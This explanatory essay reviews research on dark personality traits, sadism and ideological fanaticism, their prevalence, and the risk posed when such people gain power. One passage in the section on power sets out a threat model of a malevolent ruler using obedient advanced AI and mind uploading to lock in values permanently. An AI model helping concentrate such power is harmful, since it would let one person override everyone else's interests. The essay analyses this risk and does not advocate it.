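# Malevolent personality traits and fanaticism among those who gain concentrated power

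## What do malevolence and fanaticism mean, and why does it matter who holds power?

Malevolent personality traits, which psychologists call dark traits, are lasting tendencies to disregard other people's welfare and, at the extreme, to want to harm them. Everyone has these traits to some degree, and most of the harm they cause is local, such as cheating a customer or bullying a colleague. The harm can be far greater when someone with very high levels of these traits governs a country. Historians and psychiatrists have argued for decades over how much of the twentieth century's worst violence came from the characters of national leaders, and how much from their ideologies, their followers and the crises that brought them to office.

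Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argued that advanced technology, especially AI, could let a malevolent ruler do harm that never ends. Their argument draws on psychology, history and some speculation, and it is hard to follow without first distinguishing a personality trait from an illness and a cruel person from a fanatic.

### The four dark traits

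In 2002 the psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy as the "dark triad". Later researchers added sadism to make a dark tetrad. *Duplicity Among the Dark Triad* (Jones and Paulhus, 2017) uses an experiment on cheating to show how the original three traits differ in practice. Online workers filled in a personality questionnaire and then flipped a virtual coin for a bonus. The instructions said a software glitch allowed repeated flips, but asked people to flip only once. The program made everyone lose the first two flips and win the third, so only cheats could get the bonus. In a second run, with 441 workers, a random share were also warned that anyone who flipped again risked having their work rejected, which hurts a worker's chances of future jobs.

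Machiavellianism combines a cynical view of other people as there to be used with strategic manipulation in pursuit of one's own goals. Workers who scored high on it tended to cheat when cheating was safe, but this tendency almost disappeared when they were warned.

Psychopathy means callousness, lack of guilt and manipulativeness, often with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. People who scored high on psychopathy cheated more than others, whether or not they were warned.

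Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a feeling of entitlement and a need for admiration. It was linked to the coin-flip cheating in the first run but not in the second. But narcissistic people showed the most self-deception on an anonymous task that measures how much people claim to know things they don't.

Sadism is the enjoyment of causing or watching other people's suffering. Psychologists call it everyday sadism when they find it in people with no criminal or clinical record. A coin-flip test can't detect it, because nobody gets hurt. Althaus and Baumann's example is Hitler, who had the men behind the 1944 plot against him hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled that Hitler had the film shown again and again.

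Psychiatrists use a separate term, malignant narcissism, for a combination of traits that several writers have seen in dictators. Otto Kernberg described it in 1984 as pathological narcissism plus antisocial behaviour, a paranoid outlook, and sadism that the person does not regard as a fault.

People vary in these traits by degree, as they do in height or extraversion, and mild forms are ordinary. Plenty of people flatter a superior or enjoy a political opponent's embarrassment, but very few would enjoy watching torture. Labels such as "psychopath" depend on where someone has set the cutoff. Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" to describe people at the extreme high end of at least some of the four traits.

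### How to read a correlation and a standard deviation

Most findings about dark traits are correlations. A correlation coefficient, written r, runs from −1 to 1. At 1, two things rise together in an exact straight-line relationship; at 0, they have no straight-line relationship; below 0, one tends to fall as the other rises. In the first coin-flip experiment, with 292 people, r between psychopathy scores and cheating was .23. This is close to the average effect of .21 found in a review of social and personality psychology that Jones and Paulhus cite.

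If a trait and an outcome have a correlation of .21, about 57 of every 100 people in the top half on the trait are also in the top half on the outcome, compared with 50 if there were no correlation. The square of the correlation, here about 4 per cent, is the share of variation the two measures have in common. A correlation of this size is therefore nearly useless for judging one individual.

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent of people score more than one standard deviation above the mean and about 2.3 per cent more than two. On Jones and Paulhus's questionnaire, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement, psychopathy had a mean of 2.14 and a standard deviation of 0.70. Someone two standard deviations above the mean scores 3.54, between "neutral" and "agree". "High" in this literature usually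 means high compared with other people, so a high scorer may still reject many of the darker statements.

When few people can win power, even a weak correlation between a dark trait and success can make extreme levels of that trait three times as common among winners as among entrants. Suppose, for illustration, that the trait correlated at .21 with success in a contest that one entrant in a hundred wins. The winners would average a little over half a standard deviation above everyone else on the trait. About 7 per cent of them would be more than two standard deviations above the average entrant, compared with 2.3 per cent of all entrants. If the correlation were negative, such people would be rarer among the winners.

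### Why the traits go together

In the first coin-flip experiment, each of the three traits predicted cheating. When Jones and Paulhus put all three into one statistical model, none clearly predicted cheating independently of the other two, because the scores overlap too much. Machiavellianism correlated with psychopathy at .54, psychopathy with narcissism at .41, and Machiavellianism with narcissism at .27.

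In 2018, Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler tried to explain this by proposing that all dark traits share a core, which they called the Dark Factor, or D. They defined it as a tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly, at other people's expense or even for the sake of hurting them, along with beliefs that justify doing so. In the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*, Zettler compares D with general intelligence. About a century ago, Charles Spearman showed that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. On this account, a person's D may appear mostly as narcissism, mostly as psychopathy, or as a mixture.

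If one core produces the overlap, the correlation between any two traits equals the product of their correlations with the core. Correlations with the core of about .91 for psychopathy, .60 for Machiavellianism and .45 for narcissism reproduce Jones and Paulhus's three correlations. This is weak evidence for a single core, because three free numbers will fit almost any three correlations. Moshagen and his colleagues had a better test because they measured nine traits, including spitefulness, egoism and moral disengagement (the habit of persuading oneself that one's bad conduct is justified).

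Some personality researchers doubt that D is new. An older model of personality already contains a dimension called Honesty-Humility, and the dark triad traits all fall at its low end. Each trait also contains information that D leaves out. Still, whether the common factor is called D or low Honesty-Humility, a person with one dark trait is more likely than average to have the others.

### Traits, diagnoses and careers

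A trait score places someone on a scale, but a diagnosis of narcissistic personality disorder also requires that the person's grandiosity, need for admiration and lack of empathy cause them distress or interfere with work and relationships. A narcissist who is successful and happy with life does not qualify, however high the score. The standard instrument for psychopathy is Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which a trained rater scores 20 items for a total between 0 and 40, usually with a cut-off at 30. The checklist gives weight to criminal behaviour, and much of the research on psychopaths comes from prisons. Althaus and Baumann therefore conclude that diagnosed people are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones, who control their impulses, stay out of court and never see a therapist.

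The PCL-R items fall into two groups. One covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, hot temper and a lack of realistic goals. *What is malevolence?*, a long essay on how to measure dark traits, links the impulsive and antisocial group to imprisonment, psychiatric admission and homelessness, which don't help people reach high office. It links the callous, manipulative group to superficial charm and fearlessness, and these traits need not slow a career. Since the two groups tend to occur together, many psychopathic people undermine their own chances of gaining power. People who are very callous but not very impulsive are more worrying.

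The essay defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or to fail to value it, a distinction that applies to all four traits. Most people give a stranger's welfare a small positive weight when making a choice. A callous person gives it no weight and hurts the stranger whenever that is convenient. A sadist gives it negative weight, at least towards some people, and so counts their suffering as a gain. Callous harm tends to stop when it no longer benefits the person causing it, while a sadist has a reason to carry on. Researchers do not always separate the two. For example, one item on a common Dark Factor questionnaire, "Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable", is labelled as sadism, although a person who disagrees with it has admitted only to indifference.

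People can also want, on principle, for others to suffer. Retributivism is the view that making wrongdoers suffer is good in itself, and a person can hold it without being unusually cold or cruel. Spite is harm that also leaves the person who inflicts it worse off, with or without a moral excuse.

### Ideological fanaticism

Retributive beliefs can take an extreme form in ideological fanaticism. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the danger it poses to the far future, divides it into three components. The first is absolute factual and moral certainty, usually based on an authority considered infallible. Rudolf Hess declared that "the Führer is always right", and the Khmer Rouge had a similar slogan about their own organisation. The second is a division of humanity into a good "us" and an evil "them", which can grow to include groups with similar beliefs, as when Stalin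 had Trotskyists shot. The third is a readiness to use any means, including mass killing.

The most dangerous fanatics have all three traits. Someone with Nazi beliefs who was open to evidence might be argued out of them, and people don't act on hatred without some willingness to use violence. Strong conviction differs from fanaticism for the same reason. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time and did not waver on them, but he remained open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and rejected violence.

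A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that confident, mainstream, supposedly rational worldviews can be just as deadly. The commenter cited the killing of between 500,000 and 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. The example is fair, but it is more an objection to careless use of the definition than to the definition itself, because none of its three components limits fanaticism to the fringe or to any one side.

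Fanatics and malevolent people differ most clearly in what they will sacrifice. Many fanatics die willingly for their cause, as Japan's kamikaze pilots did, and many commit atrocities out of sincere moral belief. Malevolent people are usually self-centred, and some, like the serial killer Ted Bundy, have no real ideology. But the distinction is less clear among those who gain concentrated power. Stalin almost certainly had highly elevated dark traits, yet he repeatedly risked prison and death for communism before the revolution. People with dark traits can be drawn to a doctrine that permits cruelty, and then gain followers who are too devoted to it to notice what their leader is like.

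### The argument about power

Althaus and Baumann's case for worrying about malevolent people in power has four steps. Later work bears on each of them, unevenly.

1. *Some people have markedly high levels of dark traits.* This is the best-supported step. *What is malevolence?* collects later estimates that put psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each at roughly 2 per cent of adults or more. The figures shift a good deal with the instrument and the cut-off, and they count diagnosable cases, who are not quite the people the argument is about.

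2. *Such people reach power more often than chance would bring them there.* Althaus and Baumann list dictators who fit the description, but a list of notorious tyrants cannot show how often ordinary routes to power favour dark traits, and they say only that such people "might even be overrepresented" among leaders. A later study by Maier and colleagues (2022) found that candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point Dark Factor scale. Students are an odd yardstick for politicians, though, and candidates have not yet won anything. The argument survives in a weaker form even if this step fails. If rulers were a random draw from the population, as in a lottery, and 3 per cent of people had dangerous levels of these traits, the chance of at least one such ruler in ten successive draws would be about 26 per cent.

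3. *Once in power, they do more harm than others would.* Hitler, Stalin and Mao are the obvious evidence, and Althaus and Baumann set them against autocrats who governed less destructively, such as Atatürk and Lee Kuan Yew. They also name the main weakness themselves: historians may look harder for cruelty in the character of a leader whose rule ended in mass death. War, instability and ideology could explain much of the killing too. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* has since strengthened that rival explanation, with a count that makes fanaticism a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800. The two explanations are hard to pull apart, because the leaders of those movements so often had dark traits as well.

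4. *Technology could make the harm permanent.* Every tyrant so far has died, and rivals or foreign armies have removed many of them sooner. Althaus and Baumann ask the reader to imagine Hitler or Stalin with advanced AI that does what its owner wants, and with a way to copy a mind onto a computer and so escape death. Such a ruler might bring about value lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future and nobody can change it. No data can test this directly, and they call the evidence on a more gradual route to a worse future, through wars, arms races and weakened institutions, "fairly weak". Later work has extended the reasoning without adding measurements. The main addition, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, is that a small group with sufficiently powerful AI might not need to control a state at all. Making AI reliably obedient would then be no protection,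 since the danger would lie in the person it obeyed.

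## How common are psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder?

Estimates of the share of adults who are psychopaths range from 0.6 to 4.5 per cent, and estimates for narcissistic personality disorder range from zero to about 7 per cent. In the earlier example of ten rulers picked by lottery, the chance of at least one psychopath would be about 6 per cent at the lowest estimate for psychopathy and about 37 per cent at the highest. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method, especially which instrument researchers use and where they set the cut-off.

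### Where the line falls

A PCL-R rater interviews the person, reads case files and scores each item 0, 1 or 2. The usual cut-off for psychopathy, 30, is a convention, and some researchers use 25 to mark what they call subclinical psychopathy. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of homicide offenders, in which 27.8 per cent counted as psychopaths at a cut-off of 30 and 34.4 per cent at 25.

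The full checklist takes a lot of time, so researchers studying the general public use a 12-item screening version, the PCL:SV, which doesn't require files. Its usual cut-off in prison research is 18, with 13 for subclinical psychopathy. Most prevalence studies use no rater; participants fill in a questionnaire about themselves, and the researchers choose the cut-off score.

Psychopathy seems to be a matter of degree, so estimates of how common it is depend on where researchers set the cut-off. *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathy in the General Population* (Berluti, Ploe and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for boldness, meanness and disinhibition from 289 people recruited to match the American adult population. The scores followed a bell curve. On such a curve, lowering the cut-off from two standard deviations above the mean to one and a half raises the share of people labelled psychopaths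 from 2.3 to 6.7 per cent. A sample of 289 would contain only six or seven people above the stricter cut-off, too few to show whether scores bunch at the top, as they should if psychopaths were a separate kind of person. But Sanz-García and colleagues also interpret the wider literature as showing a continuum, including studies that used statistical methods designed to detect separate types.

A diagnosis of narcissistic personality disorder requires at least five of nine symptoms listed in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the American Psychiatric Association's handbook. The symptoms include a grandiose sense of self-importance, fantasies of unlimited success, envy, arrogance, a habit of exploiting people, and lack of empathy. Of the 256 combinations that meet this threshold, 29 contain neither exploitation nor lack of empathy, so a person can have enough symptoms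 for the diagnosis while caring about others reasonably well. Someone who exploits people and lacks empathy but has only two of the other symptoms falls short.

### Psychopathy in the general population

Sanz-García and colleagues combined 15 studies of psychopathy among adults outside prisons and clinics, covering 16 samples and 11,497 people. The pooled rate was 4.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from 1.6 to 7.9 per cent. Rates in the individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 per cent, and an estimated 97.4 per cent of the variation between samples was beyond what chance would produce (the I² statistic). The pooled rates for particular groups are therefore more useful than the overall figure.

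| Group | Pooled rate of psychopathy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Samples rated with the PCL-R or its versions | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Samples measured with other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Community adults | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

Seven of the 16 samples consisted of university students, so the overall rate of 4.5 per cent draws heavily on young people. Three more came from companies and other organisations, where the rate was 12.9 per cent. The other six came from the general community, and their rate of 1.9 per cent is a better estimate for adults in general.

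The rate for men was about 2.7 times the rate for women, though only six studies compared the two. Most rulers have been men, so the male rate is the relevant one. If the same ratio held in the community samples, an overall rate of 1.9 per cent would imply a rate of a little under 3 per cent among men.

The other instruments gave four and a half times the rate of the PCL-R family, but some of that gap may come from differences in who was tested. When the researchers put instrument and type of sample into one statistical model, type of sample still predicted the rate, but instrument fell just short of statistical significance. With only 16 samples, the two effects can't be cleanly separated. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues avoided this problem in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* by applying the main rival definitions to a single sample. They concluded,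 in the words of their subtitle, that "Definitions and measurements matter".

Britain has the lowest estimate from a national sample. In *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009), Coid, Yang and colleagues scored 638 people aged 16 to 74 from households in England, Wales and Scotland on the PCL:SV. They described their survey as the first to use a standard instrument on a representative sample of the public. They found psychopathy in 0.6 per cent of people, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.6 per cent. That is about four people in the sample, so one or two doubtful cases would change the estimate considerably. They used the lenient cut-off of 13, and the stricter cut-off of 18 could only have lowered the figure.

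### One survey, two rates of narcissism

*Prevalence, Correlates, Disability, and Comorbidity of DSM-IV Narcissistic Personality Disorder* (Stinson, Dawson and colleagues, 2008) estimates that 6.2 per cent of American adults had had narcissistic personality disorder in their lifetime, 7.7 per cent of men and 4.8 per cent of women. The estimate comes from the second wave of a national survey known as NESARC, for which experienced lay interviewers questioned 34,653 adults face to face in 2004 and 2005. They read out fixed questions, 18 of them about narcissism. Respondents counted as cases if they reported enough symptoms for the diagnosis and at least one of those symptoms had caused trouble at work or in social life.

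Trull, Jahng and colleagues (2010), in *Revised NESARC personality disorder diagnoses*, rescored the NESARC survey, counting a symptom only if it came with significant distress or impairment. The share of people with any personality disorder fell from 21.5 to 9.1 per cent. The revised scoring gives 1 per cent for narcissistic personality disorder, according to Gawda (2026), in *Narcissistic Personality Disorder*, a review of its prevalence in communities and prisons.

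Both analyses used the same respondents' answers, but the stricter rule removed about five-sixths of the narcissistic cases, compared with a little over half of all personality disorder cases. This is what one would expect, because people who think they are exceptional seldom find the belief distressing, and when they exploit others, it is mostly the others who suffer. The diagnostic manual requires that the symptoms lead to distress or impairment but does not say how many of the five needed for a diagnosis must do so, so it does not settle which rule is correct.

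Most other evidence is closer to the lower figure. Gawda cites a pooled rate of 1.23 per cent for Western countries, with a confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.4 per cent. *The prevalence of personality disorders in the community* (Winsper, Bilgin and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 46 studies from 21 countries and put the worldwide rate of "Cluster B" disorders at 2.8 per cent. Cluster B is the manual's grouping of narcissistic, antisocial, borderline and histrionic personality disorders, so 2.8 per cent is a rough ceiling on the narcissistic rate. In high-income countries the Cluster B rate was 3.7 per cent, still well below the 6.2 per cent found for narcissistic personality disorder alone under the looser American rule.

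Winsper and colleagues also found that differences in how studies assess people probably explain some high estimates. Experienced clinicians diagnosed fewer personality disorders than trained graduates did. Researchers who screened everyone and then interviewed a selection reported lower rates than those who gave the whole sample a single assessment. Only the second difference held up when the team tested the main explanations together. The NESARC researchers used a single assessment and no clinicians.

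Comparisons between countries have the same problem. The highest community rates in Gawda's review are 7.1 per cent for Turkey and 7.0 per cent for Poland. The Turkish figure comes from a self-report questionnaire, and the Polish figure describes narcissistic traits. A rate of 4 per cent for China comes from people attending a counselling centre. British researchers found no cases among 626 people. If the true British rate were 0.5 per cent, a simple random sample of that size would include no cases about 4 per cent of the time. At a rate of 1.23 per cent, this would almost never happen, which suggests that the British researchers either applied a stricter standard or studied a population with less of the disorder.

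### Has narcissism become more common?

Gawda finds no increase in narcissistic personality disorder from the 1980s to the 2020s, although many people believe that narcissism is on the rise. Only the United States has enough data for a comparison over time, and its community surveys are weak evidence. The four American community rates in the review's final selection are 0, 0.03, 2 and 6.2 per cent. Differences that large could easily hide a doubling over forty years.

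The evidence from prisons and universities is a little better. In American prisons, Cluster B disorders as a group became more common between 1980 and 2016, while the rate of narcissistic personality disorder stayed level. Gawda also cites studies that found narcissism declining across generations, which contradicts the claim that recent college students are more narcissistic than earlier ones.

Under their diagnostic rule, Stinson and colleagues found narcissistic personality disorder in 9.4 per cent of NESARC participants in their twenties, 5.6 per cent of those aged 45 to 64, a more likely age for holding high office, and 3.2 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Because this was a lifetime diagnosis, the old should have had at least as high a rate as the young if all generations were alike. Younger Americans may have been more narcissistic than earlier generations. But the interviewers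 asked how people had felt or acted most of the time throughout their lives, and older people may have mellowed or forgotten how they behaved when young. Nobody can separate these explanations with a survey taken at one date. Stinson and colleagues suspected that the disorder is less stable than the diagnostic manual describes.

### Which count matters for power

Researchers who trust the PCL-R have good reason to, because a trained rater can check what people say about themselves against records, which matters when the condition includes lying. Sanz-García and colleagues call the checklist the "gold standard" and conclude that the rate of psychopathy in the general population may be only 1.2 per cent.

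A problem with the Psychopathy Checklist is that the psychologist Robert Hare developed and tested it on prisoners. Hervey Cleckley, whose work in the 1940s strongly influenced Hare, had described psychopathy as a matter of character, marked by superficial charm, shallow feeling and no remorse. He thought some psychopaths never commit a crime. The checklist's emphasis on crime comes partly from three items, which cover juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and the variety of a person's offences. Someone who scores zero on those three can reach at most 34 of the 40 points but still needs 30 to count as a psychopath. A cold and manipulative official with a clean record would therefore have to score near the maximum on almost everything else, including the items on impulsiveness.

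In an American sample of 289 people, Berluti and colleagues found that those who scored high on disinhibition or boldness tended to report more criminal behaviour. They found no such link for meanness, the part of their questionnaire closest to callousness. With so small a sample this is far from conclusive, but if it holds up, a criminal record is a poor indicator of the trait that makes a ruler dangerous.

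Questionnaires can overcount psychopaths. It is hard to believe that university students are really four times as likely as other adults to be psychopaths. Sanz-García and colleagues suggest that the mix of degree subjects may matter, and they cite a study in which business students scored higher on psychopathic traits than psychology students did. Young people may also agree with ruthless statements to show off. Questionnaires can miss psychopaths too, because practised liars have little reason to be candid with a researcher.

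Narcissism questionnaires have a similar weakness, since someone who scores high may well not have narcissistic personality disorder. *Validation of self-report measures of narcissism against a diagnostic interview* compared questionnaire scores with interviewers' diagnoses in 123 people, who had an average of nearly three psychiatric diagnoses each. The scores accounted for only 9 to 25 per cent of the variation in the interviewers' diagnoses, though these percentages are rough because only 11 participants had the disorder.

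Requiring impairment makes sense for a psychiatrist deciding whom to treat, but it rules out the successful and contented narcissists who matter to anyone worried about power. Even the 6.2 per cent figure leaves out people who had five or more symptoms but no trouble from any of them. Many of the people it does include were struggling. In the year before the interview, 40.6 per cent had a substance use disorder and 40.0 per cent had an anxiety disorder. They were also not concentrated among the well-off. Stinson and colleagues found the disorder in 5.3 per cent of people with family incomes of $70,000 or more and in 7.4 per cent of those with less than $20,000, a difference that was not statistically significant after adjusting for other characteristics. The narcissists who worry Althaus and Baumann are probably a small part of this group, plus others whom the survey did not count.

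A reasonable estimate for psychopathy is 1 to 2 per cent of adults. Based on the British survey, it could be as low as 0.6 per cent, while the 4.5 per cent figure is plausible only under a looser definition. Narcissistic personality disorder also affects roughly 1 to 2 per cent, or about 6 per cent if a single troublesome symptom is enough. Both conditions are more common among men, and because they overlap, adding the two rates overstates how many people have at least one of them. If 1 to 2 per cent of adults are psychopaths, ten rulers picked by lottery would have about a 10 to 18 per cent chance of including at least one. Neither diagnosis requires taking pleasure in other people's suffering, so the two rates can't be used to count malevolent people.

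## How many people enjoy others' suffering?

Everyday sadism is not a psychiatric diagnosis, and psychologists have never agreed on a score that makes someone a sadist, so surveys can't count sadists the way they count narcissists. The evidence comes mainly from small laboratory experiments that gave ordinary students a chance to be cruel, and from a few questionnaire statements that tens of thousands of people have rated. About one person in six agreed with a statement about wanting some people to suffer, but this is a poor measure of sadism because an angry person can agree with it as easily as a cruel one.

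### Why sadism joined the dark triad

Researchers long treated sadism as a matter of sexual fetishes and violent crime. *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) argued that apparently normal people enjoy cruelty too, citing the popularity of violent films and brutal sports. *Cruelty in the Everyday* (Ward, 2025), a review of later research, adds the examples of online trolling, workplace bullying and pleasure in other people's misfortunes.

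Earlier studies had suggested that the dark triad did not fully capture sadism. In 2009, Chabrol and colleagues found that sadistic traits predicted antisocial behaviour even after controlling for the dark triad, and proposed the name "dark tetrad". In 2011, Reidy and colleagues found that a measure of sadism predicted unprovoked aggression in the laboratory independently of psychopathy.

Sadists differ from other malevolent people in their reason for hurting others. According to Buckels and colleagues, psychopaths have no qualms about harming people but mostly do it to get something, and they rarely put much effort into it. Narcissists tend to attack when someone threatens their self-image, while Machiavellians avoid risking retaliation unless the benefit is large enough. Only a sadist should be willing to spend time and effort hurting an innocent person for no gain.

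People take revenge for a perceived wrong and usually feel justified. Sadists need no grievance and, unlike spiteful people, need not lose anything themselves. Spiteful harm also doesn't have to cause suffering or give pleasure. *What is malevolence?*, which draws these distinctions, also cites experimental evidence that sadistic people care whether the victim is really suffering, so a taste for aggression doesn't fully explain sadism. In *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019) instead define spitefulness as harming others for pleasure even when this also harms oneself, which makes it a kind of sadism that can hurt the sadist too.

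### Killing bugs

Buckels and colleagues ran their first experiment on 71 psychology students, mostly women, who thought it was about "personality and tolerance for challenging jobs". Each student had to choose one of four unpleasant tasks: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring ice water. The researchers offered no pleasant task because most students would have chosen it.

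Those who chose to kill bugs received a modified coffee grinder and three cups. Each cup held a live pill bug and had the name Muffin, Ike or Tootsie written on it. The student had to drop the bugs into the machine and grind them up, starting with Muffin. The machine made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe from the blades. Nineteen students chose to kill, 19 to assist, 24 to clean toilets and nine to endure the ice water.

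The bug killers had the highest average score on a sadism questionnaire. With the dark triad, gender and fear of bugs held constant, each additional standard deviation of sadism roughly doubled the odds of choosing to kill. None of the dark triad traits predicted the choice once sadism was in the model.

Low sensitivity to disgust probably does not explain the result. It had almost no correlation with sadism (r = .02), and although students who are hard to disgust may not mind crushing a bug, they could just as easily have cleaned the toilets.

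The students then rated how happy, excited and aroused they felt. Among students with high sadism scores, those who had killed bugs reported clearly more pleasure than those who had not, while killing made no difference among low scorers. This is the experiment's most direct evidence that cruelty was enjoyable, but the students had chosen their own tasks, so other differences between those who killed bugs and those who didn't could have produced the gap.

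The main result is also fragile. The estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been anything from almost nothing to very large, and the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left gender and fear of bugs out of the model. Being willing to crush a pill bug also doesn't prove that someone would hurt a person.

### Blasting an innocent opponent

In their second experiment, also with 71 students, Buckels and colleagues used a victim whom the students believed to be human. Each student played a game of reaction speed against a fictitious opponent. Before every round, the student chose a level of white noise from 0 to 10, with a maximum of 90 decibels, and the winner could blast the loser with it for up to five seconds. The program let the student win six of the eight rounds and showed that the opponent had chosen 0 every time. Students therefore had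 not been provoked and had nothing to gain from hurting the other player.

For 32 of the students, blasting the opponent with noise took no effort. The strength of their blasts correlated with sadism at .57, psychopathy at .62 and narcissism at .39, so callous students were about as cruel as sadistic ones when cruelty was this easy. But students who scored high on sadism also tended to turn the noise up once they saw that the other player would not hit back (r = .42), which none of the dark triad traits clearly predicted.

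The other 39 students had to count how often a particular letter appeared in a few paragraphs of nonsense text before they could deliver each blast. They could skip the counting and spare the opponent. Sadism correlated at .40 with how often students did the counting, compared with .22 for psychopathy and roughly zero for narcissism and Machiavellianism.

Buckels and colleagues concluded that only sadists will go to some trouble to hurt an innocent person, but their experiment is too small to show that sadism matters more than psychopathy here. Even if the calculations included all 39 students, a correlation of .40 is compatible with true values from about .1 to .6, and one of .22 with values from about −.1 to .5. When the researchers put all the traits into one model, sadism narrowly missed statistical significance.

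### Evidence from later studies

In a later study, *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games*, 247 people rated different games. Those who scored high on everyday sadism liked a violent game more, even after the researchers allowed for general aggressiveness and the dark triad, though the effect was small (a standardised coefficient of .19). High scorers did not especially like a non-violent shooting game, so they were probably drawn to the violence rather than the shooting.

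There were enough studies of sadism and aggression for Thomas and Egan to publish a meta-analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analysis examining the relationship between everyday sadism and aggression* (2022). *Relationship between online trolling and Dark Tetrad personality traits* (Hidalgo-Fuentes, González-Pérez and Martínez-Álvarez, 2025) pooled the research on trolling and found that people with higher dark tetrad scores generally troll more, with no sign of publication bias.

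Psychologists still dispute whether sadism is a separate trait from psychopathy. A handbook chapter, *Sadism the dark tetrad* (2025), lists its inclusion in the dark tetrad among current controversies. In *Those who (enjoy to) hurt*, Lobbestael, Wolf and colleagues (2024) studied how the dark triad relates to sadistic pleasure, both as a lasting trait and as a momentary feeling. PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure* reports that they found people high in psychopathy were the most likely to enjoy cruelty, especially if they were emotionally detached.

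*Psychopathy and Sadism*, a systematic review, similarly finds that lack of remorse, emotional insensitivity and grandiosity predict sadism better than impulsive or antisocial behaviour does. One explanation is that someone who barely reacts to other people's fear isn't deterred by it, and can learn to find harming people rewarding. If so, callous psychopaths with good self-control, who are the most likely to succeed in a career, are also more likely to be sadists than impulsive psychopaths are.

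### What the questionnaires measure

The Short Sadistic Impulse Scale, which Buckels and colleagues used in the bug experiment, has ten items on the enjoyment of hurting people, such as "Hurting people is exciting". The Assessment of Sadistic Personality, from 2017, has statements about mocking people, pushing them around and hurting them to stay in control, so part of a high score may reflect a love of dominance. The Comprehensive Assessment of Sadistic Tendencies (CAST) gives separate scores for verbal cruelty, physical cruelty and vicarious sadism, which means enjoying violence as a spectator. An earlier questionnaire by some of the same researchers measured vicarious sadism with items such as "In video games, I like the realistic blood spurts", which a keen player of violent games might agree with without ever hurting anyone.

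CAST scores also predict willingness to hurt people better than they predict enjoyment of it. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* compares the CAST with a measure of "affective sadism", which focuses on enjoying others' suffering. Among participants who read short descriptions of someone causing emotional harm, CAST totals correlated at .37 with willingness to inflict similar harm but at only .13 with good feelings about it. When both measures were in one model, affective sadism still predicted good feelings and the CAST did not. For descriptions of harm in general, the two measures performed about equally well.

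Self-reported sadism can also change with circumstances. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2021 experiment by Themelidis and Davies in which people reported more sadism after looking at pictures of accidental or self-inflicted injuries.

None of these questionnaires has an agreed cut-off, so any rate of sadism taken from them would depend on where the researcher set one, as rates of psychopathy do.

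### One in six would like to make some people suffer

Counting how many people agree with a single statement avoids the need for a cut-off on a scale, because readers can see what the respondents agreed to. The largest public set of answers comes from the D16, the 16-item Dark Factor questionnaire, which more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries completed. *How and why aversive personality is expressed in political preferences* (Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler, 2024) used the data to study political attitudes. *What is malevolence?* reports the percentages for individual items.

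| Statement (paraphrased) | Dark answer | Chose it strongly | Chose it less strongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would like to make some people suffer, even if I went to hell with them | Agree | 6.4% | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| I would take a punch if someone I disliked got two | Agree | 7.7% | 13.4% | 21.1% |
| Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable | Disagree | 3.6% | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| I find it hard to see someone suffer | Disagree | 3.8% | 7.6% | 11.4% |

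Careless or joking answers can explain only part of these figures. Someone who clicks at random will strongly disagree with any statement one time in five. Only 3.6 per cent of people strongly disagreed that hurting others would make them very uncomfortable, so at most 18 per cent were clicking at random. Random clickers would agree with the hell statement two times in five, which would account for at most about 7 of the 16.7 percentage points. If the 3.6 per cent were instead all jokers who always pick the darkest answer, they would account for only 3.6 points. At least 9 or 10 per cent of respondents therefore probably agreed neither at random nor as a joke.

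Some people also tend to agree with whatever they read. This inflates the totals for the hell and punch statements, where agreement is the dark answer, and lowers the totals for the other two, which may be one reason the first pair is higher. Moshagen and his colleagues worded half of the D16 items in each direction so that this bias would roughly cancel out in the total score, but it still affects individual items. Shame leads to under-reporting, since people who want to hurt others have an obvious reason to deny it. *What is malevolence?* treats under-reporting as the bigger problem. That is plausible for job applicants, but less so for people filling in an online survey with nothing at stake.

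The published percentages are also unweighted, although the data set includes weights that match each country's respondents more closely to its population. Self-selection is a greater concern for the more than two million people who answered on the researchers' own website. Many of them came because of media coverage of the Dark Factor and wanted to learn their own score. About 3 per cent of the website's respondents averaged 4 or more out of 5, where 4 is the score for choosing the second-darkest answer to every item. People who seek out such a test may be darker than average, or only more curious and candid.

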